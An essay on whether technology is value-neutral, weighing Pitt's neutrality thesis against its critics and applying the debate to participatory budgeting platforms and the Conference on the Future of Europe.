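# Whether technology is value-neutral, and what follows for the design of participation platforms and other public software

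## What it means to call software neutral

The neutrality thesis holds that artefacts themselves carry no moral or political values, and that only their uses can be good or bad. Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, gives the stock example of a knife, which one person uses to commit murder and another uses to peel an orange for someone who is starving. According to the thesis, moral judgement applies to the two acts, not to the knife. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, but Miller reports that it is still common among the general public and people who develop technology.

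The question matters in practice when the technology is software for making public decisions. Suppose a city sets aside 5 million euros and lets its residents decide how to spend it. Residents propose projects on a website (a playground, a bus shelter, a weekly language class), discuss one another's proposals and then vote. Cities call this participatory budgeting, and the website is a participation platform. The people who build it cannot avoid making some decisions.

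Designers of participation platforms have to decide who may register. If anyone with an email address can open an account, some people will open several, but if registration takes many steps, only the more motivated will finish. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (Grossi, Hahn, Mäs and colleagues, 2024), a white paper on the design of such platforms, points to both effects.

Designers of participation platforms also have to decide what a visitor sees first. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (Janssens and Van De Putte, 2026) reports a median of 628 proposals per case across 19 real cases on four platforms, with 18,859 in the largest. Hardly anybody reads 628 proposals, so the ones at the top of the list probably get most of the attention.

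The ballot format is another choice. Residents might tick every project they like, rank them, or pick one. Grossi and colleagues note that the format can influence how voters think, since a ballot that asks only for approval encourages people to sort projects into good and bad. Someone also has to choose how votes turn into funded projects. The city can fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, or it can use a rule that reserves some of the money for smaller groups of voters, and the same ballots may then produce different winners. Designers can't avoid these effects by declining to choose, because a list for which nobody picked an order still appears in some order, often the one in which the database happened to store the entries.

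### Artefacts, functions and values

In this debate, an artefact is an intentional product of human activity that has a function (Heyndels, 2023, *Technology and Neutrality*). This definition includes software but excludes waste and by-products, which nobody made for a purpose. Miller restricts the word to material objects, but that makes little difference here, since a budgeting platform runs on physical machines and has effects in the world.

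A function is what an artefact is for. Heyndels distinguishes the function its makers intended from the function it actually has, because people use things in ways nobody planned. A city might add a comment section so residents can improve each other's proposals, then find that sports clubs mostly use it to recruit votes.

"Value" is harder to define. Joseph Pitt, the philosopher who has argued most explicitly for the neutrality thesis, defines a value as an endorsement of some preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. Heyndels objects that this confuses the endorsement with the thing endorsed. When a voter approves of fairness, for example, the value is fairness rather than the approval. Heyndels instead uses "value" to mean a possible object of endorsement, such as autonomy or loyalty. Miller's definition is broader and covers anything that serves as a basis for ranking some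 states of affairs above others. Endorsing is something people do, so on Pitt's definition a website could hardly contain a value, whatever its design, while Heyndels's definition leaves the question open.

The neutrality thesis concerns only moral and political values. Moral values bear on how people ought to treat each other, and the obvious one for a budgeting platform is fairness between residents. Software can also serve other kinds of value. An attractive page layout serves an aesthetic value, and a feature that saves a user time serves a prudential value, meaning that it is good for that user. Showing that software serves aesthetic or prudential values does not refute the thesis.

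### Four senses of "neutral"

People who call a piece of software neutral may mean any of these:

1. It is free of values. The software has no moral or political value as a feature of its own, which is what the neutrality thesis asserts.
2. It treats all persons alike. If two residents swapped ballots, the result would stay the same.
3. It treats all options alike. If a playground and a bus shelter of equal cost swapped all their votes, they would also swap fates.
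4. It is impartial between political views. It does not favour the left over the right, or cyclists over drivers.

Voting theorists add to the confusion by calling equal treatment of persons "anonymity" and keeping the word "neutrality" for equal treatment of options. A system can have one without the other. For example, a site that lists proposals by number of approvals treats persons alike if it counts each resident's approval once. But a proposal posted in the final week starts near the bottom of a list of hundreds, where few people will see it, so the site does not treat options alike.

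Impartiality between political views divides further into neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, a distinction of John Rawls's that *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts. Roughly, a procedure is neutral if one can justify it without appeal to any contested view of how to live. An aim is neutral if nobody set up the institution to favour such a view, and an effect is neutral if no view gains or loses ground as a result. Rawls held that an institution cannot have all three and gave up neutrality of effect as impossible. The city in the example can honestly say that it did not build its site to help cyclists against drivers, but it cannot promise that moving the argument online will leave both camps exactly as strong as before. Doing nothing would not make the city neutral either, if *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) is right that inaction also favours a side. That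 paper is about AI systems, but its point about inaction applies generally. A site can still be more or less impartial, and its operators can try to make it more so.

Trying to be neutral is itself a way of acting on a value. Content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a site removes, hides or promotes, shows this. Northeastern University's introduction to value-sensitive design, a method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, telling US lawmakers that the company builds its products "in a neutral way". The introduction argues that no system for organising content could be neutral, because somebody has to choose what to allow and what to put first. It suggests that the large platforms should instead have said that impartiality among reasonable political perspectives is one of their values, and explained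 how they pursue it.

Suppose the city's moderators hide threats against anyone who posts a proposal, whatever their party, and leave up rude but lawful criticism of every party. They are being impartial between political views because they think impartiality is worth having, and anyone who pursues it is acting on a value. Calling a view "reasonable" also involves a judgement, since Northeastern's text excludes views that espouse violence or the subjugation of others.

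The example does not show where the values are. They might belong only to the people who write the rules and run the site. Northeastern's text goes on to assert that "all technology embodies and expresses values", but moderation policy alone cannot support such a broad claim.

### Three claims of rising strength

The modest version of the case against neutrality is that designers' values influence what they build. This is a causal claim, which a historian could check by reading the design team's emails. Defenders of neutrality can accept it, because a maker's values can explain why an object exists without being part of the object. A carpenter's love for her children, for example, may explain why she built a chair without being a property of the chair.

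It is harder to show that a design makes some outcomes more likely regardless of who uses it. This is a claim about effects, and testing it means changing the design while keeping the users the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses functions and affordances to explain the underlying idea that an artefact suits some goals and serves others badly or not at all. An affordance is an action that an artefact makes possible or more likely for a given user in a given setting.

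A design can tilt outcomes even where its designers' moral values had no part in it. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) documents a limit in Polis, a platform that sorts participants into groups according to their opinions. Its developers built it, for reasons that need not be political, to report between two and five groups. A public that divides into seven camps will be reported as at most five, no matter who organised the conversation or what they hoped to learn. Organisers' reports, the press and academic papers then routinely lead with the number of groups as though it were a discovery about the public.

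The strongest claim is that a value is embodied in the artefact itself, not only held by the people around it. Effects alone do not establish this. Miller treats the dispute as one about where the value is located. A gun floating in outer space has no moral significance, and both sides can accept that values enter only with a context of use and some standard of evaluation. They disagree over whether, within that context, the value resides in the artefact or only in the context. Heyndels points out that the neutrality thesis, in its usual strong form, says that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values. Critics can therefore refute it with a single possible artefact that does, while accepting that many actual artefacts are neutral.

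Writers on technology often give evidence about a technology's outcomes and then assert that the technology itself embodies values. Some go further and call technologies moral agents, which the Stanford Encyclopedia treats as a separate thesis. One can hold that software is value-laden without supposing that it acts or bears responsibility.

### Participation platforms

The best-known platforms cover different stages between idea and decision, and Polis covers the early part. Participants see short statements one at a time and answer agree, disagree or pass, and they can add statements of their own. They cannot reply to each other directly, which *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes as a protection against adversarial exchanges. At the end, the organiser gets a map of opinion groups and the points on which they agree. Over 4,000 people took part when Taiwan's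 government used Polis to help decide how to regulate Uber.

Consul, which Madrid's city council has used since 2015, goes further and supports debates, proposals, budgeting and polls, according to *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025). In Madrid, a proposal supported by 1% of citizens goes to a binding public poll. Residents made 27,309 proposals between 2015 and 2019, according to Janssens and Van De Putte. Decidim, from Barcelona, also covers the process from first ideas to final decisions. Both platforms have a participatory budgeting module, so the imaginary city above would probably pick one of them. LiquidFeedback, which political and civic organisations across Europe have used since the early 2010s, unusually lets a participant hand her vote to someone she trusts, who can pass it on to a third person.

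### From "not value-neutral" to a duty

The white paper by Grossi and colleagues, which grew out of an October 2022 workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, draws a practical conclusion from technology's lack of neutrality. It starts from the values that define democracies, including participation, free speech and the protection of minorities. These values conflict, since protecting people from harm may require prohibiting some speech, and the paper leaves the conflicts open because different countries will settle them differently. Grossi and colleagues then state that technology is not value-neutral, especially in a democratic setting. They cite a source for this claim but give no argument. They add that concrete design decisions will affect participation in complex ways, and that designers must "be vigilant to prevent discriminatory biases and include the necessary safeguards". Bias here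 means systematic and unfair discrimination by a computer system against some people in favour of others. A safeguard is a feature or procedure meant to prevent, detect or correct a harm.

A fact about technology does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. The argument also needs a moral premise, such as that people who can foresee that their design will treat some residents unfairly, and who could prevent it, ought to do so. With that premise, the claim about outcomes is enough to establish the duty, even if the neutrality thesis, in its strict sense, were true. For example, if a registration form shuts out residents who have no smartphone, its designers have a reason to change it whether or not the form "embodies" exclusion.

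The white paper leaves trade-offs between values to each country, yet it asks designers everywhere to prevent discriminatory bias, and there is some tension between these positions. The request is defensible, since a vote that unfairly shuts people out is arguably not very democratic, but it is a value judgement, and the paper could have acknowledged that. The paper advises designers to make each design decision explicit and to support it with theory and experiment, because its authors think trial and error is too risky when a failed process damages public trust. They expect this research to yield a range of designs suited to different priorities rather than a single best one.

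### The Conference on the Future of Europe

The white paper's main cautionary case is the Conference on the Future of Europe, a consultation that the EU's institutions ran from spring 2021 to May 2022. Its online platform used Decidim, with machine translation between 24 languages. The conference's *Report on the Final Outcome* (2022) counts 52,346 participants on the platform and 652,532 in events, which could be virtual, in-person or hybrid. Grossi and colleagues mistakenly credit the platform with reaching more than 650,000 people digitally. By 20 April 2022 the platform had gathered 17,671 ideas, 21,877 comments and 72,528 endorsements, about 1.4 endorsements per platform participant.

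Grossi and colleagues argued that participation counts only if it is transparent, open and fit for purpose, and they judged that the Conference met none of these conditions. Outsiders could not follow how citizens' input became the final 49 proposals. The serious deliberation took place in four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens and in a plenary assembly, while most people could only write and endorse comments. It was unclear whether the outcome represented what Europeans wanted. The European Parliament endorsed the final report, but no clear legislative response followed.

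The official record supports much of this, with some qualification on transparency. The organisers published every contribution as open data and streamed the plenary debates, but the condensing of contributions was less transparent. A contractor, Kantar Public, grouped thousands of ideas into themes, partly by hand and partly with software, and the citizens' panels worked from those summaries. Kantar Public's *Multilingual Digital Platform of the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2022) warns against reading the contributions as the views of European citizens as a whole. People who had not said which country they lived in made 26.9% of the contributions, which makes it hard to check who was missing. The Joint Research Centre's *Harnessing innovation on online deliberation* (2025), the European Commission's own review of the lessons, lists achieving even participation across countries and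 social groups among the difficulties.

Moderation, by contrast, seems to have had little influence. Moderators hid 430 ideas, 2.4% of the total, only 11% of them for offensive content. Most of the rest were spam, duplicates or posts that proposed nothing.

The most important rule at the Conference on the Future of Europe was outside the software. By the Conference's own account, the plenary had to agree on its proposals by consensus, but that consensus needed to include only the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the national parliaments. Citizens held about a quarter of the seats. If they clearly disagreed with a proposal, it could still go forward, though the final report had to record their position. Changing Decidim's lists or buttons would not have altered this rule. Politicians had chosen it, just as programmers choose a sorting order. Before the Conference opened,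 twelve member states had asked that the Conference "should not create legal obligations".

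## The argument that technology is neutral, and the replies

The best-known example in this debate is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who directed the building of roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, built about two hundred of them. Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), argued that Moses deliberately made them low to discourage buses. Poorer New Yorkers, many of them Black, travelled by bus, so the bridges would have kept them from the beaches, while people with cars drove underneath and noticed nothing. Winner relied on Moses's biographer, Robert Caro, who quotes Lee Koppelman, a planner and associate of Moses, as saying that Moses made sure buses "would never be able to use his goddamned parkways".

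According to Miller, Winner allowed that a value may belong to a whole type of technology or only to particular examples of it. His claim of racism applied to these bridges, not to overpasses in general.

### Whether the story is true

The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed Caro's evidence in 1999. He found it implausible that low bridges had kept the beaches white, since buses had other ways to get there. Woolgar and Cooper replied in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999), whose subtitle lists the bridges among "urban legends". Joerges answered in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999) that they had misread him and that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account. Winner later repeated the story in his preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, again on Koppelman's and Caro's authority. His 1980 essay places the bridges on the parkways, but the preface places them on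 a different road, the Long Island Expressway.

Moses may have meant the bridges to exclude people and still made little difference. Koppelman's recollection is evidence about his motive, but it is little help in estimating how many more people would have reached the beach if the bridges had been higher. For that, one would need to know which roads the buses could take and how many buses ran.

Philosophers can still use the example of Moses's bridges because, as Heyndels points out about them, a possible case is enough to refute the strong form of the neutrality thesis. An imaginary bridge is not evidence of what happened on Long Island or of how often designers do this sort of thing. Even a complete and damning history might not settle the philosophical dispute, because a defender of neutrality can accept all of it.

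### Pitt's argument

Joseph Pitt does accept it, at least for the sake of argument. His chapter "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), allows that Moses may have had certain prejudices and ordered a design to serve them. In Pitt's view the prejudices were still Moses's and not the road's. Miller reconstructs the argument in three steps:

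1. An artefact embodies a value, in any sense worth arguing about, only if someone can identify the value empirically from the artefact.
2. Nobody can identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts embody no values, or they embody them only trivially.

Pitt supports step 2 by challenging readers to point to the value in a drawing of one of the overpasses. The clearance, the obvious candidate, is just one of many distances in the drawing, and he asks on what principle it is a human value when the depth of the roadbed is not. He finds no values in the finished bridge either. He sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

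Pitt also asks whose values an artifact would contain. The football stadium at his university, Virginia Tech, means prestige to the president, everything good about the university to its admirers, and a professional career to the players. He concludes that people may see their own values in the stadium even if it contains none.

Pitt's definition of a value as an endorsement that motivates action comes from his pragmatism. Someone who claims to value honesty has to show it in what she does. Pitt says it would be "cheating" to win by choosing a definition that rules out artefacts that are valuable in themselves from the start. Miller objects that the definition does exactly this, as do Costa and Andrade (2024) in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*. Pitt half concedes the point, remarking that his starting point may be "a bit hasty", but most of what follows concerns how many values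 go into an artefact, which does not repair the definition. His argument is stronger without the definition, because the challenge to point to the value in an artefact is awkward for anyone who thinks that values are in things, however they define the word.

### Does an embodied value have to be identifiable?

Miller rejects step 1, arguing that a value can be present even if nobody can detect it. He imagines a blind woman who values excellence in archery and collects memorabilia of great archers. She cannot recognise a good archer, but that does not make the archer any less excellent. Miller adds that values in technology are often effective because people overlook them. A law barring Black residents from the beach would probably have met opposition, whereas a low bridge goes unnoticed. Similarly, most passers-by never think about how dividers on a city bench stop homeless people from lying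 down.

Heyndels thinks that neither example counts against the premise. The blind woman might recognise a good archer from the way he talks, or from the time he takes to shoot. Even if she can't, other people can. Heyndels draws a comparison with Twitter's code, from which a programmer might be able to tell whether the site boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program could not. Similarly, somebody can find the bench's value even if most people miss it. A counterexample would be an artefact with a value that *no one* could identify, and Miller does not offer one.

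Heyndels is right about the examples. Miller can cite the bridges and the benches only because somebody had already worked out what they were for. But this also makes it hard to test the premise that embodied values must be identifiable. Anyone who produced evidence of an unidentifiable value would have identified it, so no example could count against the premise, and the lack of counterexamples is no reason to believe it. Suppose Moses had told nobody his reasons and left no papers. If the bridges embodied his prejudice to begin with, it is hard to see why his silence would have removed it. Heyndels does not claim to have established the premise, and complains that Pitt never says *to whom* a value must be identifiable.

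### Can anyone identify a value in an artefact?

Both critics reject step 2, but Heyndels also rejects most of Miller's reasons for doing so.

Miller begins with cases in which designers write their values down. The designers of a computer game that teaches girls to program named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values in their design documents. A technology's effects can also reveal values that nobody declared. In a 2009 video, an HP camera follows a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Photographic laboratories used to calibrate colour film with a card showing a white woman, and darker skin often came out in the wrong shade. One can also ask what reason there could be for a feature, as Winner did when he began his inquiry by wondering why the overpasses were so low.

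Miller answers the objection that wondering is not observing by arguing that scientific observation takes interpretation too. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's announcement of the electron would have been little more than a report about drops of water near charged plates. Miller compares the stadium to money. A five-dollar bill is a five-dollar bill because people generally believe it is, and one person's dissent doesn't change that. The object also limits what people can plausibly read into it, so nobody would see Virginia Tech's prestige in a dozen dingy bleachers.

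According to Heyndels, a defender of neutrality can accept much of this. For example, Miller argues that a danger sign embodies safety in its shape and reflective surface as well as in its wording. Heyndels grants that the message needs a suitable plate, but it doesn't follow that the plate itself expresses anything. In Heyndels's view, Pitt's mistake is to treat an artefact as only a physical object and then look for values among its weights and colours. An artefact also has a function, which can't be described in purely physical terms. A complete physical description of a car with a dead battery would not show that anything was wrong with it, because that depends on what a car is for.

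Researchers routinely identify the functions of things. Biologists do it for the heart, and sociologists find functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole's role in holding a group together. Historians do it for bridges, and Heyndels's example is the dispute over Moses's overpasses. Joerges challenges Caro's evidence about what the overpasses were for, and historians judge such challenges by examining sources and comparing rival explanations. Heyndels concludes that if research shows that makers built a thing for a morally bad purpose and that people mostly use it that way, the research has identified a bad value in the artefact.

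Miller thinks Pitt would find values if he looked in more places, including documents, labels and effects. Heyndels thinks Pitt will never find a value in a mere physical object, however much he looks, and first has to change his idea of what an artefact is.

Heyndels's reply shows that Pitt's test is too strict, because software has bugs even though a programmer cannot say what colour a bug is. Heyndels's step from function to value is less secure. Pitt could answer that a function is also a matter of what makers and users want, so research into it is research into them. Koppelman's testimony, for example, is about a man. Costa and Andrade doubt that Pitt would accept Heyndels's account. They argue instead that if we know an artefact's goal and how it works, we can judge it morally without deciding whether it has a value inside it. Their argument keeps most of what the critics wanted without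 using the word "embody".

Pitt's position is also odd. Kroes and Verbeek observe in their introduction that traditional ethics judges only agents and their acts. On that view, calling a gun morally neutral is as confused as calling it morally bad, because neither term can apply to a gun.

### Too many values

Pitt's conclusion allows that artefacts embody values in a trivial way, and at the end of his chapter he says that he has mainly been defending a version of this view. Every human decision draws on values, he argues, even a scientist's choice of which hypothesis to test. An artefact results from many decisions, made by the managers who bid for the contract, the engineers who argue over designs, and the people who handle production and marketing. If values pass from people into products, a great many must do so, and any choice of Moses's over the rest would be arbitrary. His example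 is the F-16 fighter jet, which delights the crowd when it flies over a football game and can also kill. Saying that an artefact embodies values would then tell us little more than that people made it.

Costa and Andrade reply that Pitt confuses people's motives for taking part in a project with what the product is for. An engineer may design brakes because she needs the salary, but the function of brakes is to slow a vehicle. The function gives a principled way to choose among the many values involved. Costa and Andrade also separate function from use, since a chair that someone throws is still for sitting on. This answers the F-16 example, because the plane is still a weapon when a crowd enjoys watching it. The distinction helps less when a thing has several purposes. A city might want its participation platform to gather residents' views, lend authority to the budget and save staff time,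 and its officials may disagree about which matters most.

Miller also answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that artefacts last. Attitudes to race in America have changed greatly since Moses's day, but a concrete bridge stays as low as it was. The New York subway has many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms. Making it accessible to disabled people would have been feasible at the start, but now it would mean digging up much of the system and moving water and power lines. Old computer systems can be just as hard to change. In 2015 a thirty-year-old Commodore Amiga still controlled the air conditioning in nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. A local high-school student had programmed it in the 1980s, and the schools still occasionally called him back to maintain it because a replacement would have cost $1.5–2 million.

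Durability is a good reason to take design decisions more seriously than most, but it does not show where the value is. Pitt could agree that the subway's stairs will keep out people in wheelchairs for decades and still call that a fact about stairs and wheelchairs. The reply also applies to some software decisions more than others. A city can change the order in which its platform lists proposals in an afternoon, but may struggle to replace the platform once several departments depend on it.

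### Who takes the blame

Pitt suspects that people deny that technology is neutral to escape responsibility, by claiming that the machine made them do it. He describes a driver who hits a child when her brakes fail. He says she cannot blame the brakes, because either she failed to maintain them or the people who made, installed or inspected them did their job badly.

Few critics of neutrality want to blame the technology itself for harm. Costa and Andrade note that no court would accept a gunman's plea that his machine gun made him shoot. When people blame guns, they usually mean that guns make some crimes easier to commit and more harmful. Heyndels holds that responsibility belongs to people, including designers whose ignorance of the harm was their own fault. Verbeek, in his chapter of the 2014 collection, argues that designers who recognise how their products shape behaviour can take more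 responsibility for it, though they will never foresee every use.

Miller points out that the accusation applies in both directions, since arms dealers also escape responsibility by saying that they merely supply neutral tools. His gravest example is Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who at Nuremberg denied responsibility for the Holocaust and presented himself as concerned only with technical matters. Speer later wrote that he had exploited the technician's "often blind devotion to his task", and connected this with the apparent moral neutrality of technology. John Danaher made the general point more mildly in a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, writing that the neutrality thesis "gives great succour to inventors and engineers".

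This doesn't affect whether the neutrality thesis is true, because people can use a true claim as an excuse. But the excuse is poor even on Pitt's terms, since he says outright that the people who design and make a machine share responsibility with the user for its proper function. His example, however, is brakes that fail. If Winner's story is right, Moses's bridges worked as planned, and Pitt's example doesn't show what designers owe to people harmed by a product that does what it was designed to do.

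### What may be built

Miller thinks the dispute also affects what engineers are allowed to build. He draws on the philosopher Eric Katz, who studied the design of the Nazi death camps. The camps' furnaces had no ornament and had extra chambers for speed. They did not keep the ashes of different bodies apart, since there would be no mourners to collect them. Miller then supposes that most of humanity has turned into flesh-eating zombies and the survivors are considering building gas chambers. He argues that if artefacts are neutral, the survivors may build the chambers in readiness, because only using them could be wrong. If Katz is right that such things are evil in themselves, nobody should build them, however desperate the situation.

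Miller considers the objection that engineers could refuse simply because they expect evil uses. He replies that this would be a weaker reason. Engineers would have to weigh the expected harms against possible benefits, which nobody does with slavery, and a neutral device must have some benefits, or it would not be neutral.

The reply is not convincing. The neutrality thesis allows moral judgement of acts, including the act of building something, so its defenders can say that preparing for mass murder is wrong whatever the benefits, just as enslaving people is. Slavery is a practice, not an artefact, so an absolute ban on it implies nothing about artefacts. Neutrality in Pitt's sense also doesn't require good uses to match the bad ones, so a death camp could have only evil uses and still have no moral value of its own.

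Miller's argument about how engineers think is stronger. Engineers who believe that technology is neutral may leave moral questions to users, and may resist talking about values because they do not see it as part of their job. That would be an effect of *believing* the thesis, and researchers could look for it whether or not the thesis is true.

### Values that cancel out

Miller's idea that a neutral device must have good uses to set against its bad ones fits a different doctrine that often goes by the same name, which Heyndels calls a weak version of the neutrality thesis. Unlike the strong version, it allows that artefacts can embody moral values, but it holds that these values always conflict and cancel each other out. (Pitt's fallback, that the values are too numerous to mean anything, is a different claim.) People who call nuclear power neutral because it can light a city or destroy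 one probably have something like the weak version in mind. Heyndels doubts that anyone could meaningfully add up the values, or that they would always cancel out.

Luciano Floridi replies in *On Good and Evil* (2023) with an analogy from mechanics. A ball may lie still because nothing is pushing it, which he calls neutral equilibrium, or because equal forces are pushing it from opposite sides, which he calls static equilibrium. Physics textbooks use these terms rather differently. Floridi argues that technology is never in neutral equilibrium, because people always design it for some users and some uses rather than others. He calls it "double-charged", meaning that moral forces pull it towards both good and evil. In his view, what looks like neutrality is at most a balance between these forces.

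The balance is usually uneven. In Floridi's examples, a coffee maker can burn someone's fingers, but its designers made it to brew coffee, and the good force is much stronger. An ordinary knife is more evenly balanced, while a child's blunt butter knife leans towards good and a bayonet towards harm. Designers can partly control which way a technology leans, for instance by making guns that fire only for a verified user. Floridi distinguishes this from "dual use", the factual point that a technology has both civilian and military applications. Two people can agree that nuclear power is dual-use but disagree about which way it leans in either application.

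This does little damage to the strong thesis, since Pitt accepts that designers have values in mind when they work. It is more effective against the weak thesis, because it implies that designers would have to achieve an even balance and could easily upset it. But Floridi gives no way to measure the forces. He says that in digital technologies the good force is much stronger than the evil one, and that these technologies are a force for good "when properly designed", a qualification that makes the claim very hard to disprove.

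Treating benefits and harms as cancelling out also ignores who gains and who loses. Suppose a participatory budgeting site requires every voter to enter a code sent by text message, and this blocks a thousand fake accounts but shuts out a thousand residents who have no phone. Even if the benefit and the harm were equal in size, the protection other voters gained would not give those residents their vote back.

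## How an artefact could carry a value

The budgeting site lists proposals by number of approvals. The programmers chose this order because it was easy to build and visitors usually want to see what other people like. The site accepts proposals for eight weeks. In week seven, a night-shift cleaner hears about the scheme and proposes a late bus, which joins the list at the bottom, below 600 others. Few visitors scroll that far, so the proposal gets few approvals and stays there. Nobody on the team wanted to put late proposals at a disadvantage, and most of them never thought about it.

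Philosophers who reject the neutrality thesis would disagree about whether this platform embodies unfairness to latecomers, because they have different accounts of how an artefact comes to have a value.

### Designing for a value

Kroes and van de Poel (2014) hold in *Can technology embody values?* that an artefact embodies a value if its designers made it for that value and, as a result, its designed properties can contribute to that value in suitable circumstances. The intention alone is not enough. People may admire pacemakers because their makers designed them to save lives, but a pacemaker so badly made that it was more likely to kill than to save would deserve no admiration, whatever its makers intended.

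Much of the chapter, which appears in Kroes and Verbeek's collection, concerns what kind of value this could be. A value is *intrinsic* if a thing has it regardless of its relations to anything else, and *extrinsic* otherwise. A value is *final* if the thing matters for its own sake, and *instrumental* if it matters only as a means. Defenders of neutrality accept that artefacts are useful, so the dispute can't be about instrumental value. Kroes and van de Poel doubt that usefulness is a value at all. They argue that people have reasons to respond favourably to anything valuable, but a knife's usefulness for cutting gives people a reason to use it only if they already have some reason to cut.

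Intrinsic value does not help either. A thing is an artefact only because of its relation to people who made it for a purpose. Without that relation it is just a physical object, and hardly anyone thinks a mere physical object has moral value by itself. That leaves extrinsic final value. A mother's wedding ring, for example, may matter to her child for its own sake because it was hers, while an identical ring from a shop would not. That value does not come from the ring's design, however, and Kroes and van de Poel count only values that result from properties designed into the artefact.

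Their main example is a sea dyke. It protects the land behind it from flooding, and they think this function can hardly be separated from the safety of the people who live there, which is a final value. A kitchen knife's function is to cut. Cutting bread may help keep someone healthy, but health is not part of the knife's function, so an ordinary knife does not embody health.

The contrast depends on how one describes the function, since one could also say that a dyke holds back water and a kitchen knife prepares food. Kroes and van de Poel come close to this problem when they discuss the hygrometer, an instrument that measures humidity. They deny that it embodies the protection of paintings, but allow that a special "museum hygrometer" might have this function.

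An artefact can also embody a value that is not part of its function. If Winner's story is true, the function of Moses's overpasses was to carry one road over another, and keeping Black residents from the beach was a side effect. But Moses intended that side effect, so Kroes and van de Poel conclude that the overpasses embodied racism.

The popularity list is different because nobody intended its side effect. Its designers wanted convenience, which is a prudential value at best. Kroes and van de Poel distinguish the value that designers *intend*, the value that the artefact *embodies* and the value that people *realise* by using it in a particular setting. A speed bump embodies road safety, for example, but it may make nobody safer on a racetrack, where drivers treat it as a test of skill. In these terms, residents who use the list realise unfairness that the list does not embody, no matter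 how many latecomers lose out.

Kroes and van de Poel suggest identifying an embodied value by asking what would result from *proper* use, meaning the use that the designers planned or assumed. They recognise that designers could abuse this test by assuming unrealistic use. For example, a city could say that its list of 600 proposals treats late ones fairly as long as every visitor reads them all. Kroes and van de Poel would consider fairness on that condition hardly relevant, because designing for values is meant to realise them in practice.

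### Klenk's objections

Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, sets out and accepts several objections to this account by the philosopher Michael Klenk. One is that nobody can tell from an object alone what its designers intended. A popularity list looks the same whether its designers wanted convenience or wanted to protect the sports clubs that post early. Design documents may help, where they exist. Historians routinely infer intentions, so this is a practical difficulty rather than a refutation, but it would be a serious one for a city auditing software it bought from a contractor ten years ago.

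Klenk also objects that if an artefact's embodied values depend on the history of its design, later use can never give it a new value, because that history is fixed. The artefact can only lose a value, when it can no longer serve the one its designers had in mind. Yet people often repurpose an artefact, and its value seems to change when they do.

Kroes and van de Poel could reply that they present their conditions as *sufficient* for embodying a value and leave open whether they are necessary, so an artefact might also acquire values in some other way. But their conclusion that the hygrometer lacks the value because it fails the conditions follows only if the conditions are necessary. A better reply may be that design continues after release, since programmers who adjust a ranking or officials who rewrite the instructions are also designing. This reply suits software, which cities update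 often, but it does not cover a case in which the users change and the code stays the same.

Another objection is that designers can have different intentions. Klenk asks whose intentions count if one engineer designs a device and records her intentions, and another makes an identical device for an entirely different purpose. Kroes and van de Poel could answer that the two devices embody different values despite being identical, just as the two rings differ in value. But that answer would not settle which value a single platform embodies if its programmer wanted convenience and the mayor wanted well-organised groups to win.

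Tollon adds, and Pitt would agree, that if the values come entirely from the designers' intentions, they seem to be in the designers' heads, and it makes little sense to say that the technology embodies them.

### Affordances that people have reason to value

Klenk's alternative does not depend on the designers' intentions. He argues that an artefact embodies a value if it has affordances that people have reason to value. The concept of an affordance comes from the psychologist James Gibson's work on perception. For example, a desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to a cat.

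Klenk argues that an artefact can carry value even though its affordances depend on users. He compares affordances to colour. Even if being red means looking red to normal observers in normal conditions, a red object is still red when nobody is looking at it. Likewise, a staircase affords climbing even when it is empty. He then argues that what an artefact affords can matter for its own sake. Curiosity, for example, is useful but also seems good in itself, and an artefact that encourages it is part of what makes that good possible.

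The popularity list makes widely supported ideas easy to find and late proposals hard to notice. On Klenk's account, it therefore embodies something good and something bad, whatever its programmers wanted. His account also allows the list's values to change while its sorting code stays the same. If the city stopped accepting proposals before it opened the site for approvals, every proposal would start at the same time, and those submitted late would no longer be at a disadvantage.

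However, nearly everything affords something that somebody has reason to value or fear. A kitchen knife affords cooking and murder. A rock, which nobody designed, affords cracking nuts to a chimpanzee and basking to a lizard. If having a valuable affordance is enough to make something value-laden, almost every artefact is value-laden, and so is much of nature. That would refute Pitt's thesis that artefacts cannot embody values, but it would come close to his fallback position that they do so only trivially.

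Tollon tries to make the account more precise by grading affordances. Some are more *meaningful* than others to a particular person. Two people can both follow a path out of a forest, but for one of them it is the way home. Affordances also differ in *force*, or how strongly they invite an action. Tollon compares differences in force to "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that exploit predictable habits of mind. He reports that when British workplace pensions began enrolling people unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37%. Workers could already join before the change, but automatic enrolment made joining easier.

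Force, meaning how strongly an artefact invites a use, is a useful idea for platforms because a city can compare how often visitors open a proposal at the top of the list and at the bottom. Grading artefacts by force is less successful as an answer to Pitt. Tollon grants that although a glass of water affords drinking whether or not anyone is thirsty, how strongly it invites drinking depends on the person. So affordances are objective but almost everything has them, while force, which separates important cases from trivial ones, depends partly on users. Tollon's own example also relies on what designers intended, since he says that an AK-47 invites lethal force more strongly than a small handgun does, given that its makers explicitly designed it to be as lethal as possible.

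### Features and functions

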